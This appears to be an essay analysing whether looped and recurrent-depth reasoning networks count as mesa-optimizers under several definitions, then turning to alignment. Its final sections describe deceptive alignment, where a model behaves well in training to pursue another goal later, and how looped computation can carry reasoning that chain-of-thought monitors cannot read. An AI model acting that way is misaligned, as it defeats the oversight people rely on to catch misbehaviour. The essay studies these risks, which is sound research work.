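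A reviewer of the essay pointed out that the condition about disturbances is redundant. If every state in the basin leads to the target, then a disturbed state does too, as long as it is still in the basin. On this reading, an optimizing system is just a system with an attractor, and Flint accepts that the two ideas are very close. In a looped network, the next latent state depends only on the current one and the problem (apart from any added noise), so starting a run from a random state tests the same property as overwriting the state halfway through.

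Flint also describes three ways in which optimizing systems differ:

- Robustness is how many aspects of the system one can disturb, and how strongly, before it no longer reaches its target.
- Duality is how far one can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. A robot moving a vase separates easily, but a growing tree doesn't.
- Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a new target. Changing a few memory cells can send the robot's vase somewhere else, whereas no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different valley.

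A recurrent-depth network that receives the problem at every step does well on the last two, because the weights act on the latent state and changing the stored problem gives the loop a new target. It is robust only to changes in the latent state, since nothing in the loop repairs damaged weights.

### Overwriting the state of a looped network

Bansal and colleagues' maze networks fit this definition closely because they are path independent, which amounts to having a very large basin and a very small target. The networks recovered when the experimenters zeroed their state or replaced it with the state from another maze.

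The 2021 networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues received the maze only at the start and could not recover after their state was set to zero. So Flint's definition separates the two designs by whether the network keeps receiving the problem as it iterates.

Some networks that solve their tasks well are not optimizing systems in Flint's sense. In most of the group-product transformers that Zhang and colleagues examined, an error written into the finished part of the answer stayed there. When Sesodia and colleagues copied a state from one run into another on the same cycle of nodes, the second run reached the first run's answer. Similarly, Flint excludes a billiard table because moving one ball while the others are still rolling changes where the balls come to rest.

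The convolutional prefix-sum networks do recover when someone flips an input bit, although they seem to build their answers from left to right, as the group-product transformers do. So two networks can both construct an answer but differ in whether they recompute the parts they have finished.

Whether HRM counts as an optimizer under Flint's definition depends on which states count as the target. The basin is often small if only the correct grid counts, since Ren and Liu found a sharp boundary beyond which HRM got stuck, but it is much larger if every fixed point counts. Both choices are legitimate because Flint allows several targets, as for a ball in a valley with more than one low point. On very easy puzzles, HRM sometimes moves away from the solution, so it doesn't reliably stay at the correct grid.

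Equilibrium Reasoners fit the definition better because they are trained from random starting states and add a small disturbance at every step. Energy-Based Reasoners also start from random states and add noise. Neither reaches the correct grid on every puzzle, but both fail rarely enough that the definition describes their usual behaviour.

Huginn probably qualifies too. Its state usually settles, and when Wang and Reid changed the text entering the loop at a late stage, the answer changed to match. For a few tokens the state cycles instead of settling, but this needn't count against Huginn, because Flint treats a stable cycle as a target set with several members. However, researchers have done few direct tests of whether Huginn recovers from damage to its state.

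### Convergence that comes too easily

An untrained loop under Bear and colleagues' constraints qualifies as an optimizing system because it has an enormous basin and one target, even though that target is arbitrary. A loop that outputs the same grid for every puzzle also qualifies.

Readers of *The ground of optimization* raised similar cases, including a metal bar whose temperature evens out and a program that keeps setting a variable to zero. Flint's definition does exclude some trivial systems, such as a bottle cap keeping water in a bottle. The water is already inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. A rock lying in a box is excluded for the same reason.

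Flint accepts other cases that look just as trivial. When asked whether putting a large black hole in the middle of a galaxy makes the galaxy an optimizing system, Flint said it does, much as a ball rolling downhill is one. Flint added that the definition was so far not a good account of agency for that reason. The essay treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley is a weak optimizing system, and adding a robot designed to get the ball to the bottom makes the system stronger, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier.

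Treating optimization as a matter of degree doesn't solve the problem for neural networks. Flint cites a feedforward network that identifies faces as an AI system that isn't an optimizing system. Suppose a program runs this network on the same photograph once a second and writes the name it outputs into a slot in memory. If someone overwrites the slot, the name is back within a second. The basin now includes everything the slot could hold and the target is a single name, but the only change is that a program runs the same network repeatedly.

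A reader pointed out that a program that keeps setting a variable to zero looks like a stronger optimizer if the variable can take more values. The basin becomes larger relative to the target, although the task is no harder. A large ratio of basin to target in a looped network therefore needn't reflect difficult computation.

Several readers suggested replacing the target set with a ranking of states and asking whether the system moves up the ranking. Flint was wary, because one can always invent a ranking that makes a system look like an optimizer. Lyapunov functions have the same problem, since almost any stable process has one. Target sets are less flexible than rankings, but an observer can still choose one after seeing where the system ends up.

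Flint's definition also leaves out some processes that look like optimization. Another reader of the essay described a program that minimizes a convex function by deriving a formula for its slope and solving for where the slope is zero. The program has no series of guesses to disturb. The model in *Solve the Loop*, which came to do well with its solver switched off, is a similar case. The definition fits the model while the solver is running but not once it is off, even if the outputs are the same.

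### Trying options or following one path

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that people use the word "optimizer" for two quite different things. A selection process can construct any of the available options, get feedback on how good it is, and try another. Simulated annealing is the standard example. Trying one option doesn't make later ones better or worse, and only the final choice matters.

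A controller gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows one path without trying the others, and each turn changes which turns it can make next. A controller also needn't represent its goal anywhere. Real thermostats store a target temperature, but Demski notes that a more complicated device could connect many sensors to many corrections without storing the target in any one part.

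In these terms, the 2019 definition covers selection but not control. Demski doesn't think this is necessarily a mistake but prefers to study both.

A looped Sudoku solver resembles a selection process in two ways, but these similarities alone don't make it one. Only the last grid matters, so a bad intermediate grid wastes only time. And if the network is path independent, no early guess rules out a later one. The prefix-sum rule has both features, but it revises its string repeatedly without selecting anything, because it never receives feedback on how good a string is.

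A Sudoku grid would be easy to check, by looking for repeated digits in 27 rows, columns and boxes. Demski observes that easy evaluation favours selection, because a process that needs little computation to check each option could check them all and take the best. A process that can't check options has to commit to one and get it right, which is control. A network trained on Sudoku therefore had a good opportunity to learn selection, but the original HRM's failures on grids with one empty cell suggest that it didn't learn it.

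A single run of HRM may be closer to a complicated thermostat. It takes in the clues and its current state and makes changes that usually help. That would fit Rodrigues and Kang's probing results, though these don't rule out a distributed score.

Demski counts local search as selection, even though it considers only small changes to its current option, and describes it as using a controller inside a search. Deciding which option to examine next is a control problem because each examination uses up time. This description fits Equilibrium Reasoners with restarts well, since code outside the network selects from up to 128 finished grids while the learned update map steers each run. If gradient descent counts as selection, an Energy-Based Reasoner also has selection inside the run, because the energy determines each step.

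Demski suggests that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis that can both apply to the same object. For example, one can analyse a chess program as a controller playing an opponent or as a selection process searching a tree of moves. A researcher who co-wrote the 2019 paper agreed, and loosely matched selection with the mesa-objective and control with the behavioural objective.

Most experiments on looped networks analyse them as controllers. They measure how often a run reaches the right answer from various starting points, or what happens after someone changes the network's state. Analysing them as selection processes requires identifying the options and the feedback inside the network. Researchers have done this for the Sokoban network but not for HRM.

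### Computing an answer or recalling how

Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes direct from amortized optimizers by when the optimization happens. A direct optimizer optimizes against an objective each time it receives a new problem, as a chess program does when it explores possible moves. An amortized optimizer has learned from many solved problems how to map a problem to an answer. Learning takes a lot of computation, but each new answer takes little, so the computation used for learning is spread over all later uses.

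Let L(x, y) measure how bad answer y is for problem x. In training, L can use an answer key. A direct optimizer solves

y* = argmin over y of L(x, y)

separately for every new x. An amortized optimizer instead chooses the weights θ of a function once, using a set of training problems:

θ* = argmin over θ of Σ_i L(x_i, f_θ(x_i))

It then answers any new problem with f_θ*(x), without evaluating L again.

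With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer would find the best possible answer, while an amortized optimizer would still find only what its training data make likely. In practice, systems often combine the two. Millidge cites AlphaGo, which uses one learned function to suggest moves, another to judge positions, and a tree search to choose a move.

A feedforward Sudoku network is an amortized optimizer, while an Energy-Based Reasoner is mostly a direct one because it runs a new descent on its energy for every puzzle. That energy is learned from solved puzzles, so it may differ from L, as happened when a learned energy favoured detours through mazes.

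### A learned step, repeated

HRM, TRM and Equilibrium Reasoners have features of both amortized and direct optimization. Each learns a step that takes a puzzle and a half-finished state and returns a better state. The step by itself is amortized, but the network applies it repeatedly to the problem at hand, and more applications can give better answers, as one would expect from direct optimization.

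Repeating a learned step can greatly reduce error even if the network contains no objective. If the step removes half of the remaining error on average, ten steps reduce the error by a factor of about a thousand. The step might do this by recognizing common mistakes and replacing them with their usual corrections. It wouldn't have to compare two versions of the state or measure the error.

Success on problems much larger than those in training is poor evidence that a looped network is a direct optimizer rather than an amortized one. Millidge expects an amortized system to be limited by how well its learned function generalizes, and doubts that present neural networks can generalize arbitrarily far beyond their training data. But a looped network repeats the same step, so only that step has to generalize. A simple local rule would explain how Bansal and colleagues' networks solved much longer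 strings and larger mazes than any in their training.

HRM's failures on nearly complete grids may be more informative. Training on easier puzzles fixed them, as expected if a learned step had been trained on too few such grids. A direct optimizer should have solved these grids most easily. It could have failed because its learned objective was unreliable on them, but an amortized step is the simpler explanation.

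In these terms, mesa-optimization occurs when training for amortized performance produces a direct optimizer inside the network. Millidge tentatively thought the main obstacle was architecture, because the networks of the time had a fixed number of layers, no recurrence and little support for branching. A reader replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that the space of feedforward networks is large enough to contain surprises.

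Recurrent-depth networks are recurrent and don't have a fixed depth. They don't provide branching, though a network could still keep several options in one latent state, as the Sokoban network does with its routes. The looped regression transformers of Gatmiry and colleagues are an example of a direct optimizer in such a loop. Their errors on the prompt's examples determine each step.

### Search as general problem solving

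*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that training is much less likely to produce search than people commonly believe. It defines search as evaluating candidates and returning the best. The more candidates a process considers, the more search-like it is. Its central examples of search are gradient descent and A*, a route-finding algorithm that extends the most promising partial route first. Its main example of something that isn't search is a thermostat.

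John Wentworth objected to this meaning in the discussion of the post. For Wentworth, a general search process accepts a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well. He counts gradient descent as a search because it accepts many different objectives. The number of candidates evaluated doesn't matter to his definition, since better methods evaluate fewer. People working on a hard problem, for example, try few complete solutions and spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies.

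The post's author accepted this description of human problem-solving and concluded that such reasoning is "not very search-like". The author also mentioned Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations by rearranging them. It doesn't evaluate any possibilities, so calling it a search would be strange. A third participant thought Wentworth's definition was so broad that it included lookup tables. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods that work on only a few kinds of problem, and that the 2019 arguments for mesa-optimization are about general problem-solving.

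Whether a Sudoku-only network can qualify depends on what counts as a separate problem. Each grid of clues specifies a different problem, and the networks have solved hundreds of thousands of new ones. But all the grids share the same rules, which the network learned in training. A trained HRM cannot take a new rule as input, such as a requirement that both diagonals contain every digit. There would be a much stronger case for counting a solver that took the rules as input along with the clues.

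A mathematical argument supports being more generous. Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-complete, so one can translate a wide range of other problems into it, including scheduling and route planning. A network that solved Sudoku of every size would therefore be, in effect, a general problem-solver. HRM works on 81 cells, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The same architecture can also learn mazes, but this makes only the training method general, because each trained network still specializes in one kind of problem.

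Energy-Based Reasoners only partly fit this definition. The descent procedure, which designers wrote, is a general-purpose search because it can run on any differentiable energy function. But once training has fixed the energy function, the whole system solves only one kind of puzzle.

Huginn accepts a wider range of problems than any of the puzzle solvers, because users can describe problems to it in words, but its success rate is far lower. An ordinary language model accepts the same range without a loop. Huginn may also rely on a large collection of special methods rather than one general procedure, which was the point of the objection about lookup tables. To find out, researchers would have to look inside the model or test it on kinds of problems that are absent from its training data.

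### Does "internal search" mean anything definite?

Richard Ngo has questioned whether "doing internal search" has a clear meaning for models such as neural networks. Another critic of the 2019 paper thought it tacitly treats a trained network as something like a program that is hard to read but has recognizable algorithms at its core. If networks aren't like that, looking for a search algorithm inside one could be the wrong way to study it.

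It is hard to identify the candidates in a Sudoku network. In a conventional solver, one line of code creates a trial grid and another checks it. In HRM, a candidate could be the grid decoded from the state, the probabilities for the digits in each cell, or the entire latent state. Suppose a cell has probability 0.6 for a 2 and 0.4 for a 6. Someone who decodes the most likely digit sees one candidate, while someone who looks at the probabilities sees two. They may disagree about whether the network is comparing options, even though they agree about every number in it.

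Still, the phrase has a definite meaning in at least one trained network, the Sokoban player, where Taufeeque and colleagues identified both the competing routes and the mechanism that chooses between them. Researchers could do the same for HRM if they specified beforehand which activations count as candidates and which as evaluations. Until someone does, much of the uncertainty about HRM comes from an underspecified question as well as missing data.

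Flint would go further and drop the question of which part is the optimizer, since a system can reliably reach its target without being divisible into an optimizer and something it acts on. One reader of the essay preferred to define optimization by the computation a system performs, even if vaguely, because it is "better to be vaguely right than precisely wrong". A behavioural definition is much easier to test on looped networks, but it doesn't distinguish a learned search from a simple rule that happens to recover from damage.

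### Five systems under five definitions

The definitions disagree most about the simplest and the most general systems. A prefix-sum network is a good example of an optimizing system in Flint's sense but fails Wentworth's test completely. The strongest case for counting Huginn as an optimizer uses Wentworth's definition. The verdicts below are for single runs after training, and the prefix-sum network is a convolutional one that receives its input at every step. A question mark in brackets means that some of the evidence needed for the verdict is missing.

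| System | 2019 mesa-optimizer | Flint's optimizing system | Demski's selection | Millidge's direct optimization | Wentworth's general search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-sum network | Probably not: a rule with no score would explain its behaviour (?) | Yes: it corrects its answer from a wrong state | Probably not: it shows no sign of evaluating options (?) | Probably not: it seems to repeat a learned rule (?) | No: it performs one task |
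| HRM | Undecided: no known score guides its steps (?) | Partly: many starting states lead to wrong grids | Undecided: it revises grids, perhaps without judging them (?) | Probably not: its failures on easy puzzles suggest an amortized step (?) | No: it can't accept new rules |
| Equilibrium Reasoners | Undecided: nobody has found a score inside the update map (?) | Yes, on most puzzles: they succeed despite random starts and noise | Undecided: the known selection happens between runs (?) | Undecided: the learned step may or may not compute an objective (?) | No: they can't accept new rules |
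| Energy-Based Reasoners | No: designers wrote the descent | Yes, on nearly all puzzles: they succeed despite random starts and noise | Yes: the energy guides every step | Yes: they descend an energy afresh for each puzzle | No: training fixes the energy for one kind of puzzle |
| Huginn | Undecided: no experiment shows an evaluation guiding its updates (?) | Probably: its state usually settles, but few tests disturb it (?) | Undecided: nobody has identified options that it compares (?) | Undecided: nobody knows whether its loop computes an objective (?) | Possibly: it accepts many kinds of problem, but its method is unknown (?) |

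## What an objective over internal states would mean for alignment

Several questions about whether HRM, Equilibrium Reasoners and Huginn are mesa-optimizers remain open. How much this matters for safety depends on what follows from that classification.

Hubinger and colleagues name two dangers. The first is unintended optimization, in which a network runs a powerful optimization procedure that its programmers never intended and could take extreme actions in pursuit of its mesa-objective. The second is a mismatched objective. Even where a learned optimizer is acceptable, it may optimize something other than the training reward, and so behave badly even if optimizing the correct reward would have been safe. In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to reach doors or to reach red things. Testing it in a maze with blue doors and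 other red objects would show which goal it learned.

They are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures "generalize to the real world". This matters for looped networks because the objectives suggested for the puzzle solvers (settling, being consistent, breaking few rules) are only about the network's own states.

### Scoring states and scoring events

An optimizer over internal states solves

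z* = argmin over z of E(z, x)

The problem x is fixed, the candidates are latent states, and E scores them. An optimizer over events in the world solves something more like

a* = argmax over a of Σ_w P(w | a) U(w)

where a is an action, w is a possible outcome, P(w | a) is the estimated probability of that outcome after the action, and U scores outcomes.

Suppose a Sudoku puzzle has contradictory clues. A network that minimizes broken rules and overwritten clues will settle on the least bad grid it can find. Correcting the clues would allow a better score, but the network's search doesn't include changes to the puzzle, because x is constant during the run. E also gives the network no reason to resist being switched off. An interrupted run may end with a worse score than a completed one, but E ranks only states, not whether a run should continue.

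The network would have a reason to influence the world only if its outputs acted on something, it had a model of their effects, and its score depended on those effects. Without that last condition, it could predict that a certain message would get the puzzle corrected and still have no reason to send it.

The Sokoban network has all three on a small scale, since it pushes boxes, has learned part of the game's rules and favours routes that reach targets. Taufeeque and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that a transformer fitting a regression to the examples in its prompt may be mesa-optimizing but isn't behaving as an agent. They also think the differences between the Sokoban network's learned values and its reward are benign.

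Deceptive alignment, the case that most worries Hubinger, requires more than these three. As he explained on AXRP, a deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it has worked out that this will let it pursue a different objective later. A score that covers only the states of the current run gives no weight to anything that happens after that run.

Looped language models are harder to assess. One that can run commands on a computer can act on the world, and its training text describes the effects of many actions. If it also scores those effects, it needn't do so in the loop. It could plan over thousands of tokens in the text it writes, while the loop only refines each token. So finding that Huginn's loop reduces some internal inconsistency would reveal little about whether the whole model pursues goals in the world.

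### Three explanations for a stable wrong grid

When a looped solver settles on a wrong Sudoku grid and stays there, at least three things could have happened:

- A failed search. The network has a score that ranks the right grid higher, but the run got stuck before reaching it.
- A mismatched objective. The network's score ranks the wrong grid at least as high as the right one, so the run succeeded by the network's own standard.
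- A procedure outside its range. No score guides the network. It applies a learned step to an input unlike those in its training, and the step happens to leave a wrong grid unchanged.

Only a mismatched objective is the inner alignment problem that Hubinger and colleagues describe. The most useful test is to improve the search, with restarts or noise, and see where the runs end. More runs should reach the right grid if the search had failed, but more should end in the wrong grids the objective favours if it is mismatched. If the network is instead using a procedure outside its range, failures should depend mainly on the type of puzzle and appear on puzzles unlike the training set wherever the run starts. A second test is to start a run at the right grid, because a network whose score ranks that grid highest should stay there.

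Equilibrium Reasoners often solve a puzzle from one random start after failing from another. If they search at all, this looks like failed search. The detours that Chen and colleagues' first maze energy favoured came from a mismatched objective. The researchers could identify the mismatch because they knew where the energy was.

HRM's failures on nearly complete grids seem to come from using a learned procedure outside the range where it works. Ren and Liu point out that HRM's training adjusts each segment separately to solve extremely hard puzzles in one go, so the network gets little practice at finishing easy ones. Training on simplified puzzles fixed these failures. It also made HRM's trajectories nearly identical for puzzles with the same row blanked out, whatever their digits, which suggests that HRM had learned a more general rule. Better training data could also have corrected a mismatched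 objective, but the original HRM tended to lose correct answers on easy puzzles and not on hard ones. That pattern fits the lack of easy puzzles in its training better than it fits any obvious preference among grids.

*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) studied wrong fixed points in six tiny networks trained on 4×4 Sudoku. In 51 selected cases, it gives computer-assisted proofs that changing the input to the loop removes a wrong attracting fixed point. The fixed point disappears in what mathematicians call a fold, where an attracting and a repelling fixed point meet and cancel. A one-dimensional example is

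f(z) = z + z² + μ

With μ = −0.01, this map has an attracting fixed point at −0.1 and a repelling one at 0.1. When μ rises above zero, neither fixed point exists, and the state moves through the region where they were.

A trap that disappears this easily looks more like an accident of the update map, or a shallow local minimum, than a sign of an objective that strongly favors the wrong grid. Even with the trap gone, the next run can still end in a wrong answer.

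### Do extra loops push harder on a flawed objective?

If a loop optimizes a flawed score, running it longer could improve the score while making the answer worse. For example, if the maze energy favoured detours, a longer descent would have more time to find one. But convergence limits this effect, because further steps hardly change the answer once the state is close to a fixed point.

Selecting among many runs can add optimization pressure even after each run has converged. Choosing the best of 128 restarts adds seven bits of optimization by Hubinger and colleagues' measure, and if the score is flawed, each restart is another chance for a wrong answer to score highly. This may be why choosing TRM's maze solutions by halting score worked less well than a majority vote.

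Most known cases in which extra loops do harm look like a simpler failure, the overthinking that Bansal and colleagues described. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) ran a version of TRM for 72 updates on Sudoku-Extreme. Accuracy peaked at 62.2 per cent after 18 updates and fell to 58.1 per cent by the end. Of the puzzles that both TRM and the paper's own network solved in the first half of the run, TRM no longer had a correct solution for 19.7 per cent 36 updates after solving them.

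After reaching a solution, TRM's state nearly settled, changing by 3 per cent per update, but the changes then grew to about 10 per cent and stayed there. Over the second half of the run, TRM changed its digits 77 times per puzzle on average, for a net increase of only 0.21 wrong cells. A network steadily optimizing a flawed objective should move towards the answers that score best on that objective and settle there. TRM's answers kept changing instead, although an optimizer that takes steps that are too large could do the same.

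The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, InfiLoop, gives the network a learned score for its own updates. The shared block produces a proposal p(t), and the network moves only part of the way towards it:

z(t+1) = z(t) + γ(t) (p(t) − z(t)), where γ(t) = e(t) / (βD(t) + e(t))

Here e(t) is the learned score of the proposal, D(t) is a running total of earlier scores, and β, which is below 1, makes old scores count for less. If βD is 0.9, a proposal that scores 0.1 moves the state a tenth of the way, and one that scores 8.1 moves it nine tenths of the way. Li and colleagues report that the trained network discounts proposals while the puzzle is unsolved and accepts the one that completes the solution, after which the state stops changing. None of the solutions in the comparison with TRM was lost within 36 updates, and the full system solved 97.9 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme.

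InfiLoop comes closer to the 2019 definition than HRM's halting head does, because its score affects the next state. But designers wrote the rule that uses the score, so training didn't find the whole procedure. InfiLoop is also a good example of a harmless internal objective, since its score only determines which activations to keep, and this protected correct answers.

Language models show the simpler failure too. In the looped model that *Think-at-Hard* (2025) examined, a second iteration corrected 8.7 per cent of predictions but turned 2.1 per cent of correct ones into errors. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models by how well each iteration predicted the next token of a prompt. The ordinary Ouro models again did best near their training depth. The versions tuned for reasoning usually did best at the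 first or second iteration, while Huginn improved steadily. The models revised their predictions about as often on harder mathematics problems as on easier ones, which would be surprising if they were searching until they found a good answer.

Olszowiec and colleagues also note that Zhu and colleagues found Ouro becomes safer with more loops, even beyond the number used in training. So extra loops can reduce a model's accuracy without making it more harmful.

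### Harm without an internal search

Many safety researchers doubt that the classification matters much. Matthew Barnett's *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020) describes a lunar lander trained on landing pads that are always red. The lander follows a short list of rules, such as firing its thrusters one way if red ground is to the left and the other way if it is to the right. It never compares plans, but if it later encounters a blue landing pad and a red crater, it will steer competently into the crater.

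Barnett argues that much more capable agents could have the same structure. An outer set of rules would identify the situation and call a suitable subroutine, and some subroutines might be powerful searches. The harm could come from the outer rules even if every search worked correctly. Inspectors who looked only for a search with a bad objective would miss the problem.

In the comments on the post, Hubinger replied that such an agent is still an optimizer, with an objective determined by a list of conditions. He also thought that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk probably require optimization, though he was "pretty uncertain about that". Barnett answered that an objective full of special cases explains no more than the source code.

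Barnett's example shows that a system can be competent at the wrong thing without performing a search. Whether severe harm requires search is a separate, empirical question, and the puzzle solvers provide little evidence on it. They do show that a network can be very capable at a narrow task even though no one has found a search inside it. This is a reason to test how a looped model that controls a computer behaves in unfamiliar situations, whether or not its loop turns out to be a search.

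Studying the mechanism is useful because no set of tests covers every situation. On AXRP, Hubinger described a model trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. In larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle, the model might get lost, find the exit or go to the arrow, and we can't tell which from its behaviour in the small mazes. Someone who knew what the model was tracking could predict what it would do before deploying it.

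The right remedy for the stable wrong grid also depends on its cause. More restarts should help if the search failed but could make the results worse if the objective is mismatched, and a procedure used outside its range may need different training data. Engineers who know only that the answer is wrong can't tell which remedy to try. A detailed diagnosis helps them more than the label "mesa-optimizer", because they can know that a network searches without knowing what it searches for or whether its search will work on new inputs.

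### Reasoning that monitors can't read

The recent safety debate about looped language models mostly concerns monitoring rather than learned objectives. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this a unique opportunity for AI safety, since people or other models can read the steps and look for signs of misbehaviour. Looping lets a model compute more between written tokens, and this extra computation does not appear in the chain of thought, whether it is a search or a fixed rule.

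The debate became urgent in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reported that part of the model uses recurrent depth. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called this "potentially reckless". Others worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

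Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains why the number of loops matters. If a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of computation, a model with 100 layers would have to write down intermediate results, which a monitor might notice. A model that looped its 100 layers ten times could finish the plan without writing anything, but so could an ordinary model with 1,000 layers. According to Pachocki, Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

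*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent...* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes that figure as reassuring but points out that loops are easier to add than layers, so a company could train a model with few loops and add more later. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much unwritten step-by-step computation an architecture allows, as part of a call for companies to disclose such information.

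The evidence that looping makes models harder to monitor is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra did better on alignment evaluations. The overview doesn't attribute the decline to looping, and a more capable model might be harder to monitor anyway. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) varied the number of loops in Ouro. On some tasks, more loops made the written reasoning less informative when the prompt told the model to hide what had influenced its answer. But they found no evidence that looped models are systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

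Monitors could also try to read the loop's states directly. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima tested this on a small looped model whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes scored perfectly at every loop, but so did probes on the model before reinforcement learning and probes given only the input. The perfect scores therefore gave no information about what the loop was doing with the leak.
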